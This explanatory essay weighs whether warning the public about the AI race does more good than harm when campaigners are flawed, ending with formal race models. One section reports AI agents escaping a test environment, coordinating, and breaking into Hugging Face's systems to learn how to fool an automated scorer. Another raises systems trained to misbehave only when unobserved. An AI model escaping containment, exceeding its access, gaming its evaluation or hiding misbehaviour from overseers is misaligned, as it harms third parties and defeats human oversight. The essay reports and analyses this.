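# Does warning the public about the AI race do more good than harm when the messengers are flawed?

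## The warning, the messengers and the audience

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first, in which each competitor has a reason to cut back on safety. The leading companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time. They are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. Some researchers, campaigners and people who work for these companies think the race could end in human extinction or in a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. They call this existential risk.

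People worried about the AI race have long disagreed about whom to warn. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, researchers, executives and the officials they could reach discussed it privately for years, partly because many of them feared that public attention would set off the race they wanted to prevent. Publicising the race means telling the general public about it and its risks, as opposed to briefing officials, companies or researchers. Supporters hope that voters and customers will demand restraint, while opponents often point to flaws in the messengers. An imperfect messenger is a person or group whose errors, overstatement, self-interest, inconsistency, conduct or unpopular associations weaken the warning. Opponents worry that an audience that stops believing one such messenger will stop believing the others too.

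### Why competitors take risks they would avoid alone

Suppose two companies would each like six more months to test their next model. A company with no rivals would probably take the time, since the delay would cost it some revenue but a bad accident could ruin it. If a close rival releases first, though, the cautious company loses customers, investors and staff, and the public gets an undertested model anyway. So both companies can end up releasing early even though each sincerely prefers that everyone wait. The incentive to rush is stronger because the winner keeps most of the gains, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on people who never entered the race.

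Anthropic gave almost exactly this reasoning in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules in place since 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February Anthropic replaced that commitment. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

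Anthropic (2026) gave two reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and that governments had moved slowly. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it publishes safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. A company that simply wanted to keep building would say the same things about its competitors, so the episode shows that a developer cited the race as a reason to loosen a promise, but not that the race caused it to do so.

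### The race in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day, about a week after the attack had peaked. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reported that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, traced some 1,200 agents that had been in contact with one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's technical report, reported that OpenAI had also missed several earlier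 signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended any of this, but critics were alarmed that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

The speed of the race is harder to establish. On 5 November METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that development at Anthropic, judging by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because Anthropic's models were helping to build their successors. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company. But Mother Jones notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence on the ground that it could help competitors. OpenAI then published research with richer data that found only a small increase on a similar measure. Outsiders can't determine which finding is closer to the truth, and they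 can examine the companies' internal work only on terms the companies set.

Law has not closed that gap. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. That duty falls short of oversight by an inspector who can say no. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the summer. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists its main parts as compulsory incident reports, independent audits, and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The original bill would also have stopped states from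 adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would let stricter state laws survive, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

The executive branch has mostly pushed in the opposite direction. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate, calling a state bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died.

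November's midterm elections may change this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. But Democrats do not hold the presidency, and Crowell & Moring call the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

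California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and what he says are about 80 known incidents in all. It is the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks, and it rests on consumer-protection law and public nuisance, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta also accuses the company of holding back information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it investigated openly, published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one, and no court has tested the allegations.

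The claim that "nobody regulates AI" is false, and an opponent can easily correct a campaigner who makes it. As of late 2026, it is much more accurate to say that no American authority has a settled power to inspect a frontier model and stop it.

### Three claims inside one warning

The usual warning about the race runs together three claims:

1. The technology is dangerous.
2. Competition makes it more dangerous.
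3. The developers answer to nobody adequate.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. Nuclear power stations are dangerous but strictly inspected. An unsupervised company may sell something harmless. And a technology that would be safe if developed patiently might be dangerous only because everyone is in a hurry, in which case the warning would depend almost entirely on the second claim.

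Reactions to the Hugging Face attack divided along these lines. In remarks printed in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He pressed the third claim hard and set aside the more exotic version of the first. OpenAI relied on the first claim. It called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, and its spokesman Drew Pusateri, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, said the suit singled out one company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This is a sensible defence, but if it is true, it is worse news for the public than Bonta's version, because replacing one company's management would not fix the problem.

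Someone who badly overstates the chance of extinction may still be right about the lack of oversight. A careful listener will reject the first claim and keep the second, but whether real audiences are that careful is an empirical question.

### How a messenger can be imperfect

Some faults are in the message, and the plainest is factual error. Such errors don't always exaggerate the danger. After the July attack, many media accounts said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The popular version was, if anything, milder than the truth.

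Overconfidence is harder to establish, because it depends on how things turn out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to start the discussion of existential risk from AI, wrote in TIME in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human being to die shortly afterwards. His book with Nate Soares is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He may be right, but other informed people dispute many of his premises, and the word "everyone" makes no allowance for their doubts.

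Putting a date on a warning expresses a kind of confidence that anyone can check against a calendar. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a widely read scenario called *AI 2027*, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that the "intelligence explosion", a runaway in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, would be happening "in 2027 after all". By writing "after all", he acknowledged that he had moved away from that date in the meantime. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months some disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. If neither has happened by the end of May 2027, his statement will not have been refuted, because a reasonable chance is not a prediction, but many people will remember it as one.

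The speaker's remaining faults are little evidence of whether the warning is correct. Anthropic publishes reports on the catastrophic risks of its models and has raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so a listener may wonder whether "our product is frighteningly powerful" is a warning or an advertisement. Acting against one's own warning is a different problem, and a messenger can have it without making any money. Fear of powerful AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, which went on to build it. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, as saying that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong".

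At least one campaigner has lost his job over hostile conduct. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, hired the former television producer John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the work shut down. A group can also suffer for conduct it never approved. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat forum of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack at once, but coverage of the attack still named the group.

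The messengers' last flaw is their narrow social base. The Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, who were mostly men and nearly all white, according to Transformer. The experts also form a small circle. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, and both are among the most quoted. Ten alarmed experts may therefore amount to fewer than ten independent opinions, and a stranger has some reason to ask who these people are, though none of this makes anybody wrong.

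### From message to outcome

Publicity can make the race safer only if several things happen in turn. The message must reach people, and they must believe it. The issue must then gain salience, meaning that people rank it higher among important problems, whatever their opinions about it. Enough of them must turn that concern into a political demand, and the demand must change what developers do, through law or through pressure from customers, investors and staff.

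A warning can fail at any step in the chain. METR's November report had poor reach because it came out in a week when the midterm elections filled the news. Belief depends on fidelity, meaning how much of the original argument survives in what the audience takes away. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the best-known failure of fidelity and the most awkward for campaigners. It set out the dangers of advanced AI for a wide readership, and it partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Some readers evidently concluded that the technology would be enormously important and that they should build it first. Salience can stay low even where belief is common; existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll. The public may also demand a related but different measure. In November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which may slow some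 construction but do not require anyone to test a model before using it.

A messenger's flaw can help a warning spread, because shocking remarks travel further than careful ones, but it can also make people less likely to believe the warning. Sherman's history shows both effects. By his account, he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article, one of the least hedged warnings in print, which turned him into a full-time campaigner. Later, his own unhedged words embarrassed the organisation that had hired him.

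Whether such a record is net positive depends on what would have happened otherwise, which could be either silence or a better messenger with the same job, money or ten minutes on television. A clumsy campaigner may easily do more good than silence and still do less than the better messenger would have done.

Staying silent also rarely stops the public from hearing about AI. Transformer contends that where AI safety researchers kept out of public argument, lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals took their place. One network of political committees that backs the industry has reported raising more than $75 million. The public also learns about the danger from events, without campaigners. In 2023 a magazine article could be the first thing a television producer in Baltimore had heard about it. By November 2026 the attorney general of California was holding a press conference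 on the subject. A campaigner who repeated the same news then added much less to what people knew, but a careless one could still do as much damage as before.

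## The arguments for speaking widely and the objections

Most of the people debating how loudly to warn the public already agree that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the risk below 25%, described the two camps in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, written just before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Moderates, who want many small safeguards, think a measured message keeps them welcome in government, universities and industry. Radicals, who want AI development stopped, think the public is sick of measured messages and might rally to a blunt one. Both camps say what they honestly believe, and each has concluded that its own beliefs also make the best publicity. That coincidence is suspicious enough to justify checking their arguments premise by premise.

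### Four reasons to tell everyone

John Sherman, the campaigner who lost his job over his "burn them down" remark, makes the simplest argument for publicity, which is that people have a right to know about a grave danger others are imposing on them. If the warning about the race is correct, the developers are imposing such a danger on everybody, so somebody should tell the public even if doing so changes nothing.

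Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), advised against building a popular campaign, and Sherman replied that a small group in San Francisco should not decide who hears about risks to his family. Leicht answered that he objected to organisations manufacturing ordinary people's participation as a strategy, not to the participation itself. His answer is fair on this point, since a right to hear about a danger doesn't oblige anyone to fund a protest. People who use Sherman's argument must also be accurate, because a right to know is a right to accurate information. A speaker who privately puts the risk at 10% but publicly says everyone will die does not respect that right.

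Another argument concerns people who are worried already:

1. Some officials and employees fear the race but keep quiet, because speaking up looks eccentric or could damage their careers.
2. Visible public concern makes speaking up cheaper.
3. So publicity lets these people act on fears they already have.

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where the other guests would say nothing bolder than that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official was more worried that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would wipe out humanity, and that the process might start within three years. Soares also reports that the members of Congress who had praised his forthcoming book privately would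 not yet praise it publicly. These anecdotes are thin evidence, because politicians often tell people what they want to hear.

Leicht gives a better example, though he draws a different lesson from it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. By his account, they did so because they believed ordinary voters really opposed it, and nobody had needed to build a movement first. The vote also suggests that public anger can stop a bill much more easily than it can produce a system of inspection, although people who mainly want the race to slow down may not mind that.

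Supporters of publicity also argue, as Transformer did, that silence leaves the subject to lobbyists and agitators. Leicht expects a broad movement to be taken over by the populists its founders hoped to keep out. He instead favours a mixture of narrow groups, each speaking for a particular constituency, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on legislation about child sexual abuse material.

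Waiting for an ideal spokesman could also lose months or years, because developers won't pause during the search and no such person may exist. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, is especially persuasive support for this argument because he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about a great deal. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), he wrote that he knew of nothing for laypeople half as good as their book at explaining the basic danger, and that it was shocking nobody had written it earlier. He still thought the choice of messenger mattered, because the book's success would make Yudkowsky and Soares more prominent, which could be good or bad depending on whom they displaced.

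### Whether hedged warnings do harm

Soares makes a more ambitious claim than any of these. He thinks the cautious warnings that most AI safety advocates give to politicians are "useless at best" and "harmful at worst". His reasoning has four steps:

1. Listeners judge a danger partly by how the speaker behaves.
2. Someone who fears extinction but talks about a milder problem, or asks for a trivial remedy, behaves as if the danger were small or embarrassing.
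3. Listeners notice the mismatch and suspect another motive.
4. So a softened warning can leave them less trusting than a plain one would have done.

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters, some of whom are his friends, to say openly that AI threatens extinction and to ask for strong rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters thought this proved Soares wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares drew the opposite conclusion. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new ones. Neither man treated regulation as a response to a threat to everyone's life, and Soares argues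 that a bill proposing annual reports gave them no reason to.

Soares admits that the veto fits both readings. Critics also made the practical objection that it is hard to name anybody who opposed the mild bill but would have supported a harsh one, least of all the companies and investors lobbying against it. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he allowed that hindsight might have coloured the memory. This is a much more modest claim, and a legislator with one chance to pass a bill might reasonably refuse to lower its odds for the sake of the public conversation.

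The endorsements for his book gave Soares newer evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national-security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People with whom they had only a slight connection, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, mostly responded well too. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. The security professionals' response is impressive for a book with that title, but nobody sent the same seven people a hedged version. Soares's friend also pointed out that bluntness might not have worked in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Some critics think politicians became more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable.

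Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what one believes. He accepts that an arrogant or overconfident manner can cause a backlash. One critic who rejects the book's thesis agreed with him on those terms, since someone who thinks the danger is real but far from certain can also say so without embarrassment. Soares's argument is therefore a case against euphemism that doesn't justify overstating one's beliefs.

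### What a popular movement might cost

Leicht published his essay two weeks before the book came out. By a movement he means widespread concern about AI safety that somebody has organised into a constituency to put pressure on politicians. One of his objections concerns policy:

1. A mass movement needs a simple demand and clings to it, because changing the demand feels like betrayal.
2. The AI policies worth having keep changing as the technology changes.
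3. So a mass movement will end up pushing for policies that no longer help.

Leicht gives the example of a legal threshold at 10^25 calculations spent on training a model, which he says would be basically unworkable now because the balance of computing power between training and running models keeps shifting, as does the strength of Chinese models. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and use the number of deaths to check that they were still on course, but nobody can measure progress against the risk of extinction that way. Leicht therefore expects people to lose interest in the original cause and turn to jobs, inequality, the environment and dislike of technology companies. The data-centre measures that voters passed in November 2026 look much like the drift he predicted, although data centres provoke plenty of local opposition even where AI safety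 campaigners aren't involved.

Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united very different people behind one policy and, he says, could not redirect them to another. A reader objected that much of the same coalition has since regrouped under the same leader, who now tells them that elites thwarted Brexit. If so, movements can change their demands. The reader added that this kind of expansion seldom produces good policy, so Leicht's conclusion could still be right even if this premise is wrong.

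Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as large and simple as leaving the European Union, but Yudkowsky and Soares's book supplied one, a worldwide halt. That demand does not need rewriting whenever developers change their methods, so Leicht's objection about shifting demands applies most strongly to the moderates. The demands they consider useful make poor slogans, and mainstream AI safety organisations reject a halt, even though it makes a good one.

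Leicht's other objection concerns credibility and would apply even if a movement chose perfect policies. Politicians treat a wave of calls from voters as a sign of the public mood only if they think the calls are spontaneous. If it emerges that wealthy funders paid to start a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern about AI as astroturf (fake grassroots support), including the genuine support that defeated the moratorium.

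Leicht expects experts to lose credibility as well. Few outsiders know the AI safety field well, so a movement's worst moments would define the field for everyone else. Research on environmental protest describes a radical flank effect, in which an extreme group changes support for moderate groups with the same cause. Leicht accepts that this effect can help the moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. He doubts the public could do that when both groups get money from the same few donors.

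The charge of astroturfing has probably lost some force since he made it. In September 2025 politicians had few ways to judge whether voters cared about AI. A midterm exit poll has since shown how much voters care, so politicians no longer have to infer the public mood from a telephone campaign. The danger to experts does not depend on elections and has not gone away.

### The warning as an advertisement

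Companies that warn about their own products face a different suspicion, that the warnings are marketing. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI. He reasons that AI companies need vast sums of money and can justify them only by promising the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation.

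Serazio grants that the risks may be real and does not offer his argument as evidence against them. He also does not measure whether a warning has ever raised sales or a company's valuation. His study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs, which suggests a limit to the argument, because companies evidently don't think customers want to hear about extinction. If the warnings help companies sell anything, it is probably shares, and a company that uses them this way also risks attracting regulation.

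The argument fits poorly with people who want the whole industry closed, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, although they do have a book to sell. It may still hurt independent campaigners. Some people who dislike AI already believe that companies invented the idea of superintelligence to make their products sound better than they are, which gives them a reason to ignore MIRI along with Anthropic. This would be a credibility spillover, in which one messenger's faults reduce people's trust in others with a similar warning.

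### Warning too early or too simply

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, worried in 2023 that the campaign to warn the public might be succeeding too soon. Leading scientists and company heads had just begun to warn of extinction, and the press was reporting it urgently. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that AI capable of such harm was most likely more than ten years away. He asked people to imagine 2028 with no catastrophe, some ordinary harms and many useful products. The scientists and politicians who had staked their reputations on the warning would look silly and be harder to recruit again just as the real danger began. Researchers call it a false alarm effect when people respond less to later warnings after an earlier one did not come true.

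He did not think publicity had been a mistake, and said that starting so early might well prove necessary. He wanted campaigners to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, and to explain why the work had to start anyway. He also advised them not to antagonise researchers who study present harms such as bias, since they would probably look right first. Others answered that AI would still be advancing so visibly in the 2030s that nobody would think the warnings foolish, and he called this a strong counter-argument. One sceptic expected the reverse, because people who enjoy a technology for ten years without being hurt tend to conclude it is safe.

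So far, events have supported the more hopeful view. The embarrassment Ó hÉigeartaigh imagined is still two years away, and the Hugging Face attack and the midterms have made politicians more interested in AI. But his worry applies more strongly to the warnings others have issued since then that give specific dates.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more concerned about what a short message leaves out. The full warning is that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it in haste could ruin everyone, including the builder. In his example, a friend who hears this warning grasps AI's power first, because it is easier to understand than the hazard, and decides that the right people had better build AI before the wrong people do. The friend then goes off to help them. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several important cases, which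 he felt unable to name, and that he feared it most among national-security officials. Such harm is an attention hazard, because the warning draws new competitors into the race.

He has a second worry about people who learn only that AI is "dangerous". Suppose AI systems misbehave in public, developers train them to stop, and the incidents become rare. Someone with a vague idea of the danger will think the developers have solved the problem. But the training might have produced systems that misbehave only when nobody would catch them. People who haven't heard of that possibility won't know to ask about it, and public concern could fade when it is most needed.

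Karnofsky still wants people to spread the message. He asks them to aim for listeners who could defend their view in a long argument, and he expects friends and regular readers to come closer to that than the audience of a viral post. In 2023, some enthusiasts for press coverage set a much lower bar. They argued that newcomers would remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everybody, but that this was the most important part and anyone who wanted more could find it.

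These positions are closer than they look, because the detail Karnofsky most wants to keep, that AI could destroy its own makers, can be stated briefly. People who understand it have much less reason to join the race. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conveys it in six words. The title is crude about probability, but it rules out the idea that the right people could build superintelligence safely by getting there first.

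### How reviewers received one book

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what the systems end up wanting. They argue that a superintelligence with alien goals would have no use for humanity and would kill everyone. They therefore want an international treaty to stop AI development. Under it, inspectors would monitor anybody with more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024, and governments would bomb a rogue state's data centres as a last resort.

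Shlegeris welcomed the book but rejected its thesis. In his review, he complains that it shifts between two claims. The first, for which he has some sympathy, is that everyone would die if somebody built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. The second is that everyone would die whenever anybody built it. But by the time superintelligence arrives, researchers may have spent years working with powerful AI and watching it go wrong, and the book barely addresses why that experience would not help. He would have backed a weaker claim, that survival is uncertain and that the public should demand that developers keep the chance of extinction extremely low.

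He tentatively wanted more people to read the book anyway. Some readers would believe the parts he considers wrong, but he thought this would do only slight harm and was better than never encountering a serious argument about the danger. He had more doubts about the authors as public figures. He expected them to be less likeable without a script, and said they sometimes strike machine-learning researchers as "blowhards".

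Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, felt "pretty agnostic" about whether the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was good for the world. He said so in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered his short review, which had called the book disappointing. MacAskill has put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 10%, and he wants to try many partial measures at once, including ways to slow AI down at the critical moment. He feared that readers might neglect these measures, accept a dangerous concentration of power to get a ban, or decide that a ban would never happen and give up. He added that fear of encouraging defeatism would not justify misleading people about one's views.

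MacAskill also reported a case of spillover. He had tried to interest someone who took AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double all charitable spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and was annoyed by what they considered a dumb idea. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was largely to blame. The evidence is one conversation and a guess about its cause, but the possible loss was huge. The same article also turned Sherman into a full-time campaigner, and nobody knows how many people it moved in either direction.

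MacAskill's exchange with Bensinger showed that moderate messages can be misunderstood too. More than 100,000 people saw MacAskill's review on social media. Bensinger thought it meant MacAskill more or less wanted governments to let the race continue. But MacAskill considers the situation crazy and thinks the option to slow down would be extremely valuable. He accepted that readers who did not know his wider views might have missed his alarm, while Shlegeris thought Bensinger had misread him. Either way, an expert in the same small field thought MacAskill was complacent, which is the kind of misunderstanding Soares expects cautious language to cause.

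Of the three, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025) is the most critical of the book. Collier says she is seriously worried about superintelligent AI, but she rejects the idea that anything that draws attention to the risk must be good, because small differences in the account of the risk lead to different policies. If a single AI could leap far beyond human ability almost overnight, research on present systems would teach people little and a ban might be the only hope. If progress is more gradual, people will get several chances to notice trouble and correct it. She thinks the book's proposed limit on chips makes sense only if one expects the leap, an assumption she says the book barely defends. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a sudden leap.

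Collier wrote that she cared less about whether the book raised awareness than about whether its arguments were sound. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she conceded that she had described the leap too extremely. She also said she would have agreed with a title announcing an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone would die.

Alexander, another moderate, recommended the book to ordinary readers. He regretted the space it gives to enforcement, because hostile critics often say that Yudkowsky wants to start nuclear wars. But he noted that most Americans with an opinion on AI already disliked it, and thought that exactly the right book might turn that dislike into sudden political change.

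Press reviewers disagreed about how much the authors' manner matters. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treats the truth of the central claim as the only question that matters. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but notes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book a chore to read and regrets this because it should have been a wake-up call. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* has a blunter subtitle, "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this".

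Shlegeris, MacAskill and Collier all think that the danger is serious but that the book does not show it to be nearly certain. Their attitudes to the book's publicity differ mainly because they expect different effects on half-persuaded readers. Shlegeris expects such readers to be better informed than before, while MacAskill fears they will support the wrong plan or become fatalists. None of them had evidence about this, and both Shlegeris and Collier said they could not predict how laypeople would respond.

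### Disagreements about values and disagreements about facts

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about the effects of publicity:

- Do people have a right to hear about a danger even if telling them achieves nothing, or does some harm?
- How much accuracy may a speaker give up to reach more people? Collier would give up very little, while the enthusiasts for press coverage would give up a good deal.
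- What chance of extinction is too high to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and who should decide?
- Should a campaigner risk losing a modest law for the sake of a franker public debate?

Evidence could settle others, at least in part:

- Soares thinks blunt warnings earn more trust than hedged ones. An experimenter could give both to similar audiences.
- Leicht and MacAskill think a flawed or extreme messenger damages others with the same cause. This predicts that people who have just heard such a messenger will trust a moderate less.
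- Karnofsky thinks listeners remember the power of AI and forget the hazard. Researchers could ask them some weeks later what they remember and what they want done.
- Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a warning that fails to come true makes the next one less effective. Earlier false alarms about other dangers should show how large the loss is and how long it lasts.
- Serazio thinks talk of extinction makes AI more attractive to buyers or investors. Surveys and market prices could show whether it does.
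- Leicht thinks movements drift towards easier causes and that politicians discount support which somebody has organised. The history of AI campaigns since 2023 bears on both claims.
- Shlegeris thinks the value of a flawed messenger depends on who would otherwise have had the audience. This is also a factual question, but it will usually be the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe the speaker who stayed at home.

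## Models of races, warnings and credibility

Formal models can't settle these factual disputes, because their results depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. But building a model forces people to state their assumptions, and some ordinary assumptions about races and messengers have surprising consequences.

### Safety and speed in a race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI either works, with a probability equal to the team's safety level, or causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.6 therefore runs a 40% risk of disaster.

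Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on its enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The leader has to leave its rival with nothing to gain by overtaking:

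1. Call the leader's safety *s*, its lead in capability *L* and the rival's enmity *e*.
2. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just under *s* − *L*. Its AI would then work with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *L* to the rival.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the rival values that success at 1 − *e*. Losing is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).
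4. The rival stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *L*, which means that *s* can be no higher than *L*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and disaster is 70% likely. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which it would prefer to losing because it values losing at zero. Halving enmity to 0.5 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.6. But if a stronger rival cuts the lead to 0.1 while enmity stays at 1, the safety level falls to 0.1 and disaster becomes 90% likely.

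These percentages show that a race can be very dangerous even when both teams know the exact risk and neither is careless. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure capability and safety on one scale.

### Publicity about danger and publicity about who is ahead

Campaigners who talk about the AI race usually tell people both that the technology is dangerous and that somebody is winning. In the model, these two messages have different effects.

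The teams in the model already know the danger, so a warning can change their behaviour only by changing what they want. Enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Suppose a team with enmity 1 learns that a disaster would be twice as far below victory as it had thought. A rival's success now lies halfway between victory and disaster, so enmity falls to 0.5 and the leader's safety doubles. This supports Karnofsky's advice to make sure people hear that AI could destroy its own makers. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to competing states and also finds that expected safety rises or stays the same when disasters become worse on average.

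The effect of a warning also depends on who hears it. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the derivation above uses only the rival's. However frightened the leader is, it can't take more care unless its rival is frightened too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar among states. If autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

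So a warning that reaches only the leading company or country may achieve nothing through the leader's own choices. It could still work through law, which the race model leaves out. A rule that forced both teams to a safety of 0.8 would leave the lead unchanged and cut the risk of disaster to 20%. Campaigners therefore have good reason to want voters to demand binding rules, provided they also cover the rival.

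Publicity about who is ahead is riskier. Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average chance of disaster under their formulas is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know everyone's. A team that doesn't know any capabilities cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it has little reason to do so.

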